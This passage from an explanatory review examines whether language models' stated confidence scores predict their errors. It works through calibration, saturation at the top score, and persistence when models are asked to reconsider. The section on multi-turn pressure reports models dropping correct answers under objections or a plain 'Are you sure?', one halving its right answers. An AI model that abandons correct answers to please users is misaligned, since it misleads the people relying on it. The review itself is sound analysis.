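r = (accuracy above − accuracy below) × √(q(1 − q)) ÷ √(p(1 − p))

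A difference of 20 points looks large, but it can't produce a correlation much above 0.22 here, even if half the scores are high and half are low. GPT-4o is already close to that limit. (The split also throws away any ordering of the scores within each group, so the correlation for the raw scores could be somewhat different.)

With 187 questions, the standard error of r is about 0.07. GPT-4o's correlation is therefore about three standard errors above zero, Mistral's is one and a half, and GPT-4-turbo's is indistinguishable from zero. So there is decent evidence of a weak signal only in GPT-4o. The signal is of some use, since 40% of GPT-4o's answers with scores below 95 are wrong, compared with 20% of those with scores of 95 or more. But a 20% error rate at such high scores means the model is still badly overconfident.

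The GPT-4o split corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6. Lucky guesses limit the AUROC to about 0.75 on a two-option test with two-thirds accuracy, so the score is roughly 40% of the way from chance (0.5) to the maximum. The 46 puzzles add little evidence because the standard error of r is 0.15, which means only a strong correlation would be detectable.

GPT-4o offered even betting odds on more than half of the causal questions, yet it often scored its answers to the same questions above 95. Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no internally coherent sense of confidence. The odds are weak evidence for this, since the model may have misunderstood the request for them, but the effects of asking it to think again are better evidence.

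### Whether the model keeps its answer

Pawitan and Holmes found that answers the models kept when asked to reconsider were more often right than answers they changed. Whether a model kept its answer was also a better guide to accuracy than its stated confidence score. The second answers were often less accurate overall than the first. These findings are compatible because overall accuracy falls whenever more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

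Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each two-option question in a set correctly, and treats "think again" as a fresh attempt. It then repeats a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The first answers it keeps are right 84% of the time (0.49 ÷ 0.58), and those it changes were right 50% of the time, so the correlation between keeping an answer and being right is 0.37. A perfectly calibrated confidence score stated before the model answered couldn't match this, because it would be 70 for every question.

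A second attempt gives information about how reliable an answer is even when the model cannot judge its own reliability. It can also separate answers with the same confidence score, because a model that states a confidence of 100 for every answer may still change some of them.

When a model changes its answer to a two-option question, a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right, so accuracy falls only if more than half of the changed answers were originally right. If thinking again were just a fresh attempt, accuracy would stay the same, so the request itself must push models away from right answers.

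Suppose the same model treats half of the requests as a hint that it made a mistake, and switches whether or not its answer was right. It then keeps 35% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The correlation drops to 0.20, and the accuracy of its second answers drops from 70% to 50%. Keeping an answer is still a sign that it is right, but the new answers are worse than the old ones. A user who sees the model change its answer therefore has reason to check the question, but the change is a poor reason to accept the new answer.

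*Second Guess* (2026) tested small open models by asking them 100 questions from each of several benchmarks twice, the second time allowing "I don't know" as an answer. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, a Llama model kept 49 of its 59 right answers and 19 of its 41 wrong ones, a correlation of 0.39 between keeping an answer and being right. IBM's Granite kept 37 of 47 right answers and 21 of 53 wrong ones, for a correlation of 0.40. On the easier CommonsenseQA, Llama kept 74 of its 80 right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones, for a correlation of only 0.22. These correlations are higher than the 0.01 to 0.21 for stated scores on causal judgement, but the models and questions are different. Checking whether a model keeps its answer also misses many errors, since 28% of the answers Llama kept on MMLU-Pro were wrong.

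#### The wording of the request

The wording of the request to reconsider strongly affected how often the models in Pawitan and Holmes kept their answers. This is a serious problem for using persistence to measure confidence, because a model's confidence in an answer it has already given shouldn't depend on how the next message is worded.

In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model had 131 right answers before being asked "Are you sure?" and 132 after, because it corrected ten wrong answers and changed nine right ones to wrong. Another model fell from 133 right answers to 67 after the same question. For that second model, a changed answer was very weak evidence that the original was wrong.

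Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine reasoning models on 700 questions. After each correct answer, they sent the model eight objections in random order. Some objections only expressed doubt, some were rude or expressed hurt, and some proposed a specific wrong answer. For every model, proposing a wrong answer was the most or second most effective way to change its answer. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective for most models.

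The models differed even more. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, at 94.9%, but abandoned 347 of its 664 right answers at least once in response to pressure. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, abandoned 30 of 621. A user who judged the two models by their persistence would conclude that Claude was less reliable, although its initial answers contained fewer mistakes.

The length of the second reply matters too. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to distinguish wrong answers the model would keep from those it would correct, then applied it to right answers. With replies cut to 96 tokens, the probe also predicted which right answers Qwen3-4B would abandon, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 depending on the layer. With 1,024 tokens allowed, it did no better than chance, at 0.41 to 0.49. One reading is that a model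 with little room to reason has a general tendency to switch, whether it is right or wrong, while a model with more room corrects wrong answers for different reasons than it abandons right ones. If so, whether a model keeps its answer is a better test of that answer when the model can work through the problem again.

### Six models and three short texts

A more recent study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, appears to show that stated confidence is useless or worse in current models. Brianne Lee, an independent researcher, collected three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender and to give a confidence score for each match. The table pools results from four versions of the prompt.

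| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation | r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 | 0.043 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The confidence scores varied little, so the differences in points between right and wrong matches are small. GPT-4o's correlation of −0.27 comes from scores that were between 4 and 5 points higher on wrong matches than on right ones. Claude's correlation of 0.12 comes from scores that were about 2.5 points higher on right matches. The narrow spread doesn't explain why the correlations are weak, since GPT-5.6 Sol's scores varied the most and had almost no correlation with correctness, while Gemini's varied less than half as much and had a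 clearer one.

The p-values for the correlations are too low because they treat every match as an independent observation. Each session produced three matches, and a model had to use each label once, so it could get none, one or all three right, but never two. Lee tests accuracy on whole sessions for this reason but does not do the same for the correlations, and acknowledges this as a limitation. Claude's correlation would stop being significant at the 5% level if the dependence reduced the effective number of observations by about 16%, and Gemini's would do so with a reduction of about 6%. The negative correlations for Grok and GPT-4o would remain significant even if each session counted as a single observation.

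GPT-4o's 396 matches are 132 readings of the same three texts, so its negative correlation might mean only that it was most confident about a text it usually got wrong. This is likely because the youngest writer's answer is the most formal and hedged of the three, and the oldest writer's is about ice hockey. A model that judges age by style will be wrong on the texts whose style seems the strongest evidence of age. In the plainest version of the prompt, GPT-4o attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult 34 times out of 42.

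Pooling the prompts may also have contributed to the correlation. Claude's accuracy was 94% with no background, 69% when the prompt said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, and 100% when it pointed out that writers adapt to their audience. If Claude's confidence also varied with the prompt, the correlation would partly reflect differences between prompts.

The study shows that current models can be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones when a question contains a misleading cue. It provides little evidence of how often this happens, and guessing who wrote a paragraph is quite different from solving logic or mathematics problems.

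*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) also has dependent observations. Claude, Gemini and GPT models each marked 153 assignments under 27 configurations and gave a confidence score with every mark. The scores varied little, with standard deviations of 3 to 5.4 points. Their correlations with the size of the marking error were −0.001, 0.049 and 0.113, whereas a useful score would have a negative correlation. The p-value for GPT's 0.113 is 3 × 10⁻¹³, but that assumes 4,131 independent observations, and the marks came from only 153 assignments. If each assignment counted once, 0.113 would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. It is safe to conclude that the confidence scores were uninformative, but not that GPT was more confident when its marks were further off.

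*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) also reports no strong correlation between correctness and confidence, rated from 1 to 10, on medical terminology questions. The researchers left out responses whose ratings they couldn't easily extract, which may have affected the result.

### The correlation of 0.07

Li and colleagues, in whose study Claude 4.5 abandoned half its correct answers, also report a correlation of only 0.07 between confidence and correctness (p = 0.079) and an AUROC of 0.57. Confidence averaged 93.5% and ranged from 75% to 100%. They conclude that reasoning models become overconfident through their own reasoning.

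These results all concern confidence computed from token probabilities, not stated confidence. The models ended each response with "The correct answer: X", and the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens in that phrase: "The", "correct", "answer", the colon and the letter of the chosen option.

Four of those five tokens are the same every time. If a model is certain to write those four and gives the letter a probability of x, the formula returns the fifth root of x. A letter probability of 71% then becomes a "confidence" of 93%, and 24% becomes 75%. The reported range of 75% to 100% could therefore correspond to letter probabilities from roughly chance among four options to certainty. An average of 93.5% is not in itself evidence of overconfidence, particularly as the models' initial accuracies ranged from 82% to 95%.

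Taking the fifth root doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't explain the low AUROC. Variation in the probabilities of the fixed tokens might explain it, for example if a model sometimes gave a high probability to another way of beginning the sentence.

It is also unclear what "correctness" means here. Li and colleagues divide the answers by confidence into three groups of 193. The total of 579 is almost the same as the 578 questions that GPT-5.1 got right at first. If the correlation comes from the same answers, it measures whether models kept their right answers after objections, and it excludes answers that were wrong at first. As expected, models abandoned more of the lowest-confidence answers (9.3%) than of the highest-confidence ones (6.2%), but that is about 18 answers against 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

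The probability of the answer alone can be much more informative. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) measured the probability that DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned to its chosen option on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions. That probability averaged 0.554 when the model was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. The result of 0.07 therefore describes one way of reading token probabilities on factual multiple-choice questions, and it isn't evidence about the confidence scores that models state.

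### Tests in which stated confidence tracks errors

The best evidence on mathematics indicates that a model's stated confidence helps distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) asked three mid-sized open reasoning models for a confidence score with each answer. The table shows the AUROC of a single stated score.

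| Model | MMLU-Pro maths (1,351 questions) | GSM8K (1,319) | AIME 2024 and 2025 (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.763 | 0.671 | 0.563 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.853 |

On MMLU-Pro maths, a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one nearly four times out of five. On GSM8K, the AUROC is 0.67 to 0.70, a clear improvement on GPT-4, which stated 100% every time in 2023. The 60 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students, are too few to support any conclusion. The figure for gpt-oss-20b has a standard deviation of 0.21, probably because the model made so few mistakes.

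If a model got 95% of GSM8K right, an AUROC of 0.69 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.15 (assuming bell-shaped scores).

Del and colleagues also tested agreement between two separate attempts, which is a cleaner version of asking a model to think again because the second attempt doesn't see the first. On MMLU-Pro maths, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the single stated score. In GPT-4o and its contemporaries, by contrast, whether a model kept its answer when asked to think again was a better guide than its stated score. The stated score probably did better in Del's study because those models' scores vary enough to be informative, while two attempts can only agree or disagree. Averaging the two signals raised the AUROC to 0.855, so they evidently help detect different mistakes.

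*ConfidenceBench* (2026) covers larger commercial models and reports accuracy and Brier scores but no correlations. The Brier score is enough to put a floor under the correlation. The best straight-line prediction of correctness from confidence has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)(1 − r²), and the raw scores can't do better than that. Therefore

r² ≥ 1 − Brier ÷ (p(1 − p))

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. Since p(1 − p) is 0.182, r² is at least 0.435 and r is at least 0.66. By the same calculation, r is at least 0.59 for GPT-5 in its standard setting and 0.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three values are far higher than any in the 2024 tests. Other models in the same benchmark did badly. Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.251 at 57.8% accuracy, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have had by stating 57.8% confidence every time. Gemini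 3.1 Flash-Lite was much worse, at 0.367.

A correlation as high as 0.66 may come in large part from models recognising hard questions, which is useful but easier than spotting a mistake in one of several similar problems.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made up of 2,925 trick questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One describes a prominent theoretical physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics and gives Edward Witten and Albert Einstein as the possible answers. The models had to choose without looking anything up.

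| Model and setting | Error rate | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 88.1 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoner | 10.6% | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.4 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 99.2 | 92.6 |
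| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 90.8 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 91.1 | 81.4 |

Seven of the eight rows show lower confidence on wrong answers, by between 6 and 21 points. Hu and colleagues don't report how widely the scores vary, so the exact correlations are unknown. But a score between 0 and 100 can only vary so much around a given mean, and for Gemini with low thinking this implies a correlation of at least 0.19, even though it made only 73 errors. (Gemini also helped to write the questions, which may have flattered its accuracy.)

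DeepSeek's chat model had the highest error rate, and its confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right. Missing knowledge explains only some of its errors. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, as in "Did Albert Einstein receive the Nobel Prize in Physics?" When DeepSeek's model got both questions right, it still chose the wrong scientist 34% of the time, compared with 41% when it got at least one wrong. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the figures were 6% and 37%, so a user could catch many of its mistakes by checking the facts one at a time.

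## How often errors carry the highest confidence score

Saturation means that stated confidence scores cluster at or near the top of the scale. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and gives 970 of its answers a score of 100. If 20 of the other 30 answers are wrong, then 280 of the 300 errors have the highest score.

| Score | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
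| 100 | 690 | 280 | 970 | 28.9% |
| Lower | 10 | 20 | 30 | 66.7% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0% |

Of this model's 300 errors, 280 have a confidence score of 100. The other 20 are among the 30 answers with a low score. A low score is therefore a good warning, because two-thirds of those answers are wrong, but rechecking all 30 would still miss most of the errors. A score of 100 is almost no reassurance, since it lowers the chance of an error only from 30% to 28.9%.

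When a model gives only two confidence scores, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that have the lower score. Here that is 0.5 + ½ × (20/300 − 10/700) = 0.53. The correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.14, which is more than four standard errors from zero in a test of 1,000 questions. A paper could therefore truthfully report a highly significant link, even though only one error in fifteen has the lower score.

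Let s be the share of answers at the top score. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates at the top and below it, which rearranges to

overall error rate − error rate at top = (1 − s) × (error rate below top − error rate at top)

The last bracket can't exceed 1, so the error rate at the top score can be at most 1 − s below the overall rate, which is 3 points in the example. Even if all 30 low-scoring answers were wrong, 27.8% of the answers at 100 would be wrong too, and AUROC would be only 0.55. As s approaches 1, the difference disappears. GPT-4o's logic arguments are the extreme case, since every score was 100 and the error rate at 100 therefore equaled the overall error rate.

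### A test for unusable scores

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) measured saturation in seven small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Cacioli preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each model answered 524 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and stated its confidence as a percentage after each answer.

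On average, 91.7% of a model's scores were 95 or above, compared with a predicted share of more than 60%. The lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a score below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

Cacioli then applied a validity test adapted from personality questionnaires, where psychologists check whether someone has answered carelessly before they interpret the results. It counts scores of 50 or more as high and the rest as low, and sorts the answers into four cells: right or wrong, with high or low confidence. The steps are:

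1. Call the scores invalid if they take fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of them are on the same side of 50.
2. Stop if any of the four cells contains fewer than five answers, because there is too little data.
3. Note a warning if 95% or more of the scores are on one side. (After the first step, this can only happen at exactly 95%.)
4. Find the share of right answers with low confidence. Call the scores invalid if it is at least 50% and its confidence interval stays above 40%.
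5. Find the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Call the scores invalid if it is at least 95% and its interval stays above 90%.
6. Check whether low confidence is more common on right answers than on wrong ones. If it is, by more than 5 points and with an interval that excludes zero, the scores run backwards and are invalid.
7. Report the correlation between confidence and correctness, which doesn't affect the verdict.

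Scores that cross a threshold without meeting the condition on the interval are "indeterminate". All seven models failed at the first step.

"Invalid" is too strong a word for some of the scores that fail. The separated scores in the ten-answer table identify every error, yet they fail the first step because they are all above 50. A model that is right 98% of the time and gives low scores to all of its wrong answers and no others would also fail. In an earlier validation of the test, the average AUROC was 0.357 for models that failed and 0.624 for models that passed. The best of the seven small models scored 0.683, which is above the average for models that passed.

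The two models with no low scores must have given confidence scores that varied somewhere between 50 and 100, although Cacioli also describes their confidence as a constant. A constant has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the lowest AUROC of the seven models was 0.527. Cacioli makes a sounder practical objection, that a system can't decide when to abstain using a signal that is the same for nearly every answer.

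Rescaling doesn't solve this, because answers with the same score still share a score afterwards. In the thousand-question example, 100 becomes 71, the accuracy at that score, for both the 690 right answers and the 280 wrong ones. Telling them apart requires other information. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a model that runs on users' own devices and states an average confidence of about 99% on trivia and grade-school maths. On the maths problems, response length predicted errors better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.680. Comparing five answers to the same question worked better still, with an AUROC of 0.788.

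Cacioli's results come from factual questions, small models and one short prompt, with each model always choosing its most likely next word. A more detailed prompt might produce usable scores. Cacioli also tried a prompt with ten verbal classes instead of percentages, but five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, possibly because the prompt asked for confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether words work better than numbers.

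A follow-up, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), covers 33 frontier models (the most capable ones available) on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The models' stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. It is most helpful on applied professional knowledge and least helpful on formal reasoning and natural science.

### Small models on a hard reasoning test

Small models are also badly overconfident when the questions require reasoning. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave five models 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, each with up to ten options. They varied the wording of the question prompt, then asked for a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was right. They repeated the exercise, asking for a percentage instead.

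| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Excess over accuracy (points) | Excess when asked for a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 94% | 78 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 98% | 71 | 70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 93% | 67 | 65 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 90% | 61 | 70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 83% | 60 | 32 |

These averages imply a very high error rate near the top of the scale. If Mistral's scores averaged 98, fewer than a fifth can have been below 90. Even if every answer with a score below 90 was wrong, about two-thirds of the answers at 90 or above were also wrong.

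The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any working, which probably lowered their accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out any wording of the question for which fewer than 80% of a model's replies contained a readable number. Llama's much smaller excess in the last column therefore comes from a single wording. Mistral had the same problem with one wording, for which only 42% of its replies to the first request were usable.

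The gap also depends on the difficulty of the test. On four easier benchmarks, the stated scores were about as well calibrated as the models' token probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, the stated scores were 25 to 60 points higher than the token probabilities. These comparisons don't show how well the stated scores separate correct answers from wrong ones.

### Frontier models at 90 and above

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested flagship models from six companies on 41 questions about invented financial documents. Most questions require the model to link several facts, such as which version of a fund's rules applied on a certain date and whether that version allowed a purchase. Each model answered every question three times and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the results when the models were given only the relevant documents.

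| Model | Answers at 90–100 | Error rate, all answers | Error rate at 90–100 | Errors with scores below 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 0 of 18 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 89% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 5 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 11 of 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 10.6% | 7.1% | 6 of 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 8 of 13 |

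For GPT and Gemini, a score in the nineties provides no information beyond the overall error rate. Gemini's scores averaged 99.9, so at most three of its 122 answers scored below 95, and its error rate at 95 or above must have been about 13% to 15%. By contrast, more than half of Qwen's and Claude's errors had scores below 90, and about 95% of their answers above 90 were right.

Sánchez also ran the questions with irrelevant documents added to the folder. Qwen's overall error rate doubled to 26%, but its error rate on answers with a confidence score of 90–100 rose only to 6.6%, because it gave lower scores to many more answers. In the same score range, Gemini's error rate rose to 20.4% and Muse-Spark's to 21.8%. Sánchez concludes that stated confidence can't be trusted, which fits some of these models much better than others.

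The test is small, and three attempts at one question are not independent. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". This especially affects the count of high-confidence errors, because right answers that the grader rejects are likely to have high confidence scores. With the extra documents, 72% of the wrong answers that included a confidence score had a score of 80 or more. After a provisional regrading, that fell to about 50%.

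Models can also give most of their answers the top rating when the scale has only two levels. *FirmCORe* (2026) tests models' reasoning about which companies could work together, and counts an answer as right only if all four of its parts are right. Qwen3.6-27B labelled 90.2% of its answers in Chinese "High" confidence, and 31.9% of those were wrong. For Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus, the error rates for "High" answers were 34.6% and 39.6%.

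Some frontier models use the whole confidence scale. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores across the full range, and its accuracy rose with its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave scores near 25 or between 80 and 100. Some spread is expected because a quarter of the questions are unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can give those a low score just by detecting that its answer is a guess.

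Asking a model for its confidence before it attempts a problem also seems to produce fewer extreme scores. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Of the 87 that were well posed and still open, it gave only one a chance of 90% or more, and it failed to solve that one. Its forecasts averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems (10%). The AUROC was 0.714, about two standard errors above chance with so few successes. A forecast of success isn't the same as confidence in a finished answer, but the result shows that a model can rarely use the top of the scale and still be very overconfident.

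### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and many contributors introduced in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale Labs' leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and a single calibration error computed from its stated confidence. Together, these numbers put an upper limit on a model's average confidence, but neither is an error rate at top confidence.

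The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so it can't be smaller than the average gap. A model's mean confidence is therefore at most its accuracy plus its calibration error, and it reaches that limit if the model is equally overconfident in every group.

The table applies this to results from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *HLE-Verified* corrected many flawed questions and answers and retested models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the text-only questions.

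| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected (points) | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 49 | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 57 | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 29% | 63 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 46 | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 46 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 36 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 32 | 79% |

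If Gemini 3 Pro's mean confidence was close to its limit of 97%, at least 70% of its answers had scores of 90 or more. Its error rate on those answers would be almost a third at the least, and probably nearer its overall rate of 52%. This is an estimate, because a model can also have a large calibration error if it is extremely overconfident on some answers and much less so on others. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the limit of 79% means at least about a sixth of the scores were below 95. These figures are not enough to work out how often those two models were wrong when they gave their highest scores.

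Mistakes in the exam account for part of the apparent overconfidence. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Over the whole exam, the corrections removed about 15% of GPT-5.2's apparent errors. Some mistakes in the exam probably remain, since the reviewers couldn't settle whether 689 of the 2,500 questions were sound.

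### What an error at 100 means

Taken literally, a confidence score of 100 is a probability of 1, which means the answer cannot be wrong. A single wrong answer at 100 is therefore enough to prove the score false, while a single wrong answer at 99 proves very little. Researchers ask for this literal meaning when they define 100 as "certain" or "full confidence" in the prompt.

Models' scores break other rules of probability too. The probabilities of four competing options can't add up to more than 100%, so if one option has 100%, the other three must have 0%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, when researchers presented four competing options as the models' own answers, the models' confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers measured it.

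A probability should also stay the same when nothing relevant changes. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) cut off the end of Qwen3-32B's working on a set of maths problems and asked the model for a confidence score for each partial solution. It gave the highest score to 62% of them. When the researchers put a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem and left the working unchanged, the share rose to 90%.

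A score of 100 can also be read more leniently, as a rounded way of saying "very sure". Models often state confidence in multiples of five, and if they round to the nearest five, 100 would stand for anything from 97.5 up. Up to 2.5% of answers scored 100 could then be wrong without contradicting the score. At that rate, one error in 40 such answers would be unsurprising, but four or more would occur less than 2% of the time.

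Rounding can explain some results on easy tests. Scale AI found that OpenAI's older o1 and o3-mini models averaged 100% confidence on grade-school maths problems but got about 4% wrong, and some of those errors were mistakes in the answer key or the grading. Rounding can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate of about 15% on the financial documents. In the thousand-question example, rounding could account for only 24 of the 280 errors among the 970 answers with a confidence score of 100.

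For a saturated model, accuracy at a score of 100 changes with the questions, so past accuracy is not a reliable way to interpret the score, even for a user who does not treat it as a probability. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was about 98% both on Sánchez's financial documents and on a simpler quiz about reading charts, but its error rate was 17% on the documents and 3% on the quiz. A user would need to know how hard the questions were to interpret the 98%.

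## Comparisons across benchmarks and across models

Comparing models can produce a misleading correlation between confidence and accuracy, just as pooling easy and hard benchmarks can. A more accurate model can be more confident than a less accurate one without being any better at identifying its own mistakes. This is one reason studies that compare benchmarks or models can report much stronger correlations than question-by-question tests.

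### The hard-easy effect

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six question sets and reported an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. Weighting their results for each set by its number of questions gives 81% and 72%, but the gap is 9 points either way. The table shows the average over the eleven models for each set.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
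|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage, from a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a US law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Guessing how long a person will live | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging answers that the researchers supplied | 52% | 69% |

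Models were underconfident on the two easiest of the six sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known since the 1970s that people show it too. It arises because confidence varies less than accuracy. Across the six sets, average confidence falls by only about 4.6 points for each 10-point drop in average accuracy, although the correlation between the two is 0.74.

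A model can show the hard-easy effect whether or not its stated confidence helps identify errors. Suppose a model's stated confidence is always 40 percentage points plus half its true chance of success. It states 85% on questions it has a 90% chance of getting right, and 55% on questions where its chance is 30%. It is underconfident on the first group and badly overconfident on the second, but its stated confidence still ranks the questions correctly by chance of success. A model that always states 80% is also underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell them apart.

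About half of the answers supplied in HaluEval were deliberately false, so accuracy is 52% for every model, and models differ only in how much confidence they give those answers. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's was 60%.

### LifeEval and the true probability

In most tests, researchers see only whether an answer was right, not how likely it was to be right. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to avoid this problem. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

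US life tables give the true probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

p = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i, once reached), summed over i from k − r to k + r

where both chances are for someone of that sex who has already reached the stated age. A guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years, and a guess about a newborn is very unlikely to be within one. The task stays the same while the difficulty changes, and the model can see the difficulty in the question.

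When the margin widened from one year to 20, average confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. The guesses themselves were nearly as good as possible for every model except the smallest Llama, averaging between 53% and 55%, compared with 56.8% for the best possible guesses.

Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far more than others. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises as the best achievable probability falls. A coefficient of 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty, and 0 means that it falls as much as the best achievable probability does. The coefficient averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so its average confidence stayed at about 80% almost regardless of difficulty.

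Models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the responses for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 22% of them, including more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses with no such signs, but only 45 of R1's and 35 of Gemini's were left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that a model can follow difficulty without the tables. It had 692 clean responses and a coefficient of 0.18 on them. (Whether reasoning itself causes the improvement is a separate question, since the two groups of models differ in other ways.)

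#### Why 0.94 is compatible with a result near zero

The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Both averages are far above the correlations of 0.01 to 0.21 for GPT-4o and its contemporaries on causal questions, but the two sets of correlations measure different things.

Part of the difference arises because LifeEval uses the true probability instead of the outcome. If it had recorded whether particular people died within the stated range, both correlations would have shrunk by the factor derived earlier, sd(P) ÷ √(p(1 − p)), where sd(P) is the standard deviation of the true probability. The averages above imply an sd(P) of at least 29 points, so the factor is about 0.59 or a little more, and the correlations would have been roughly 0.55 and 0.3.

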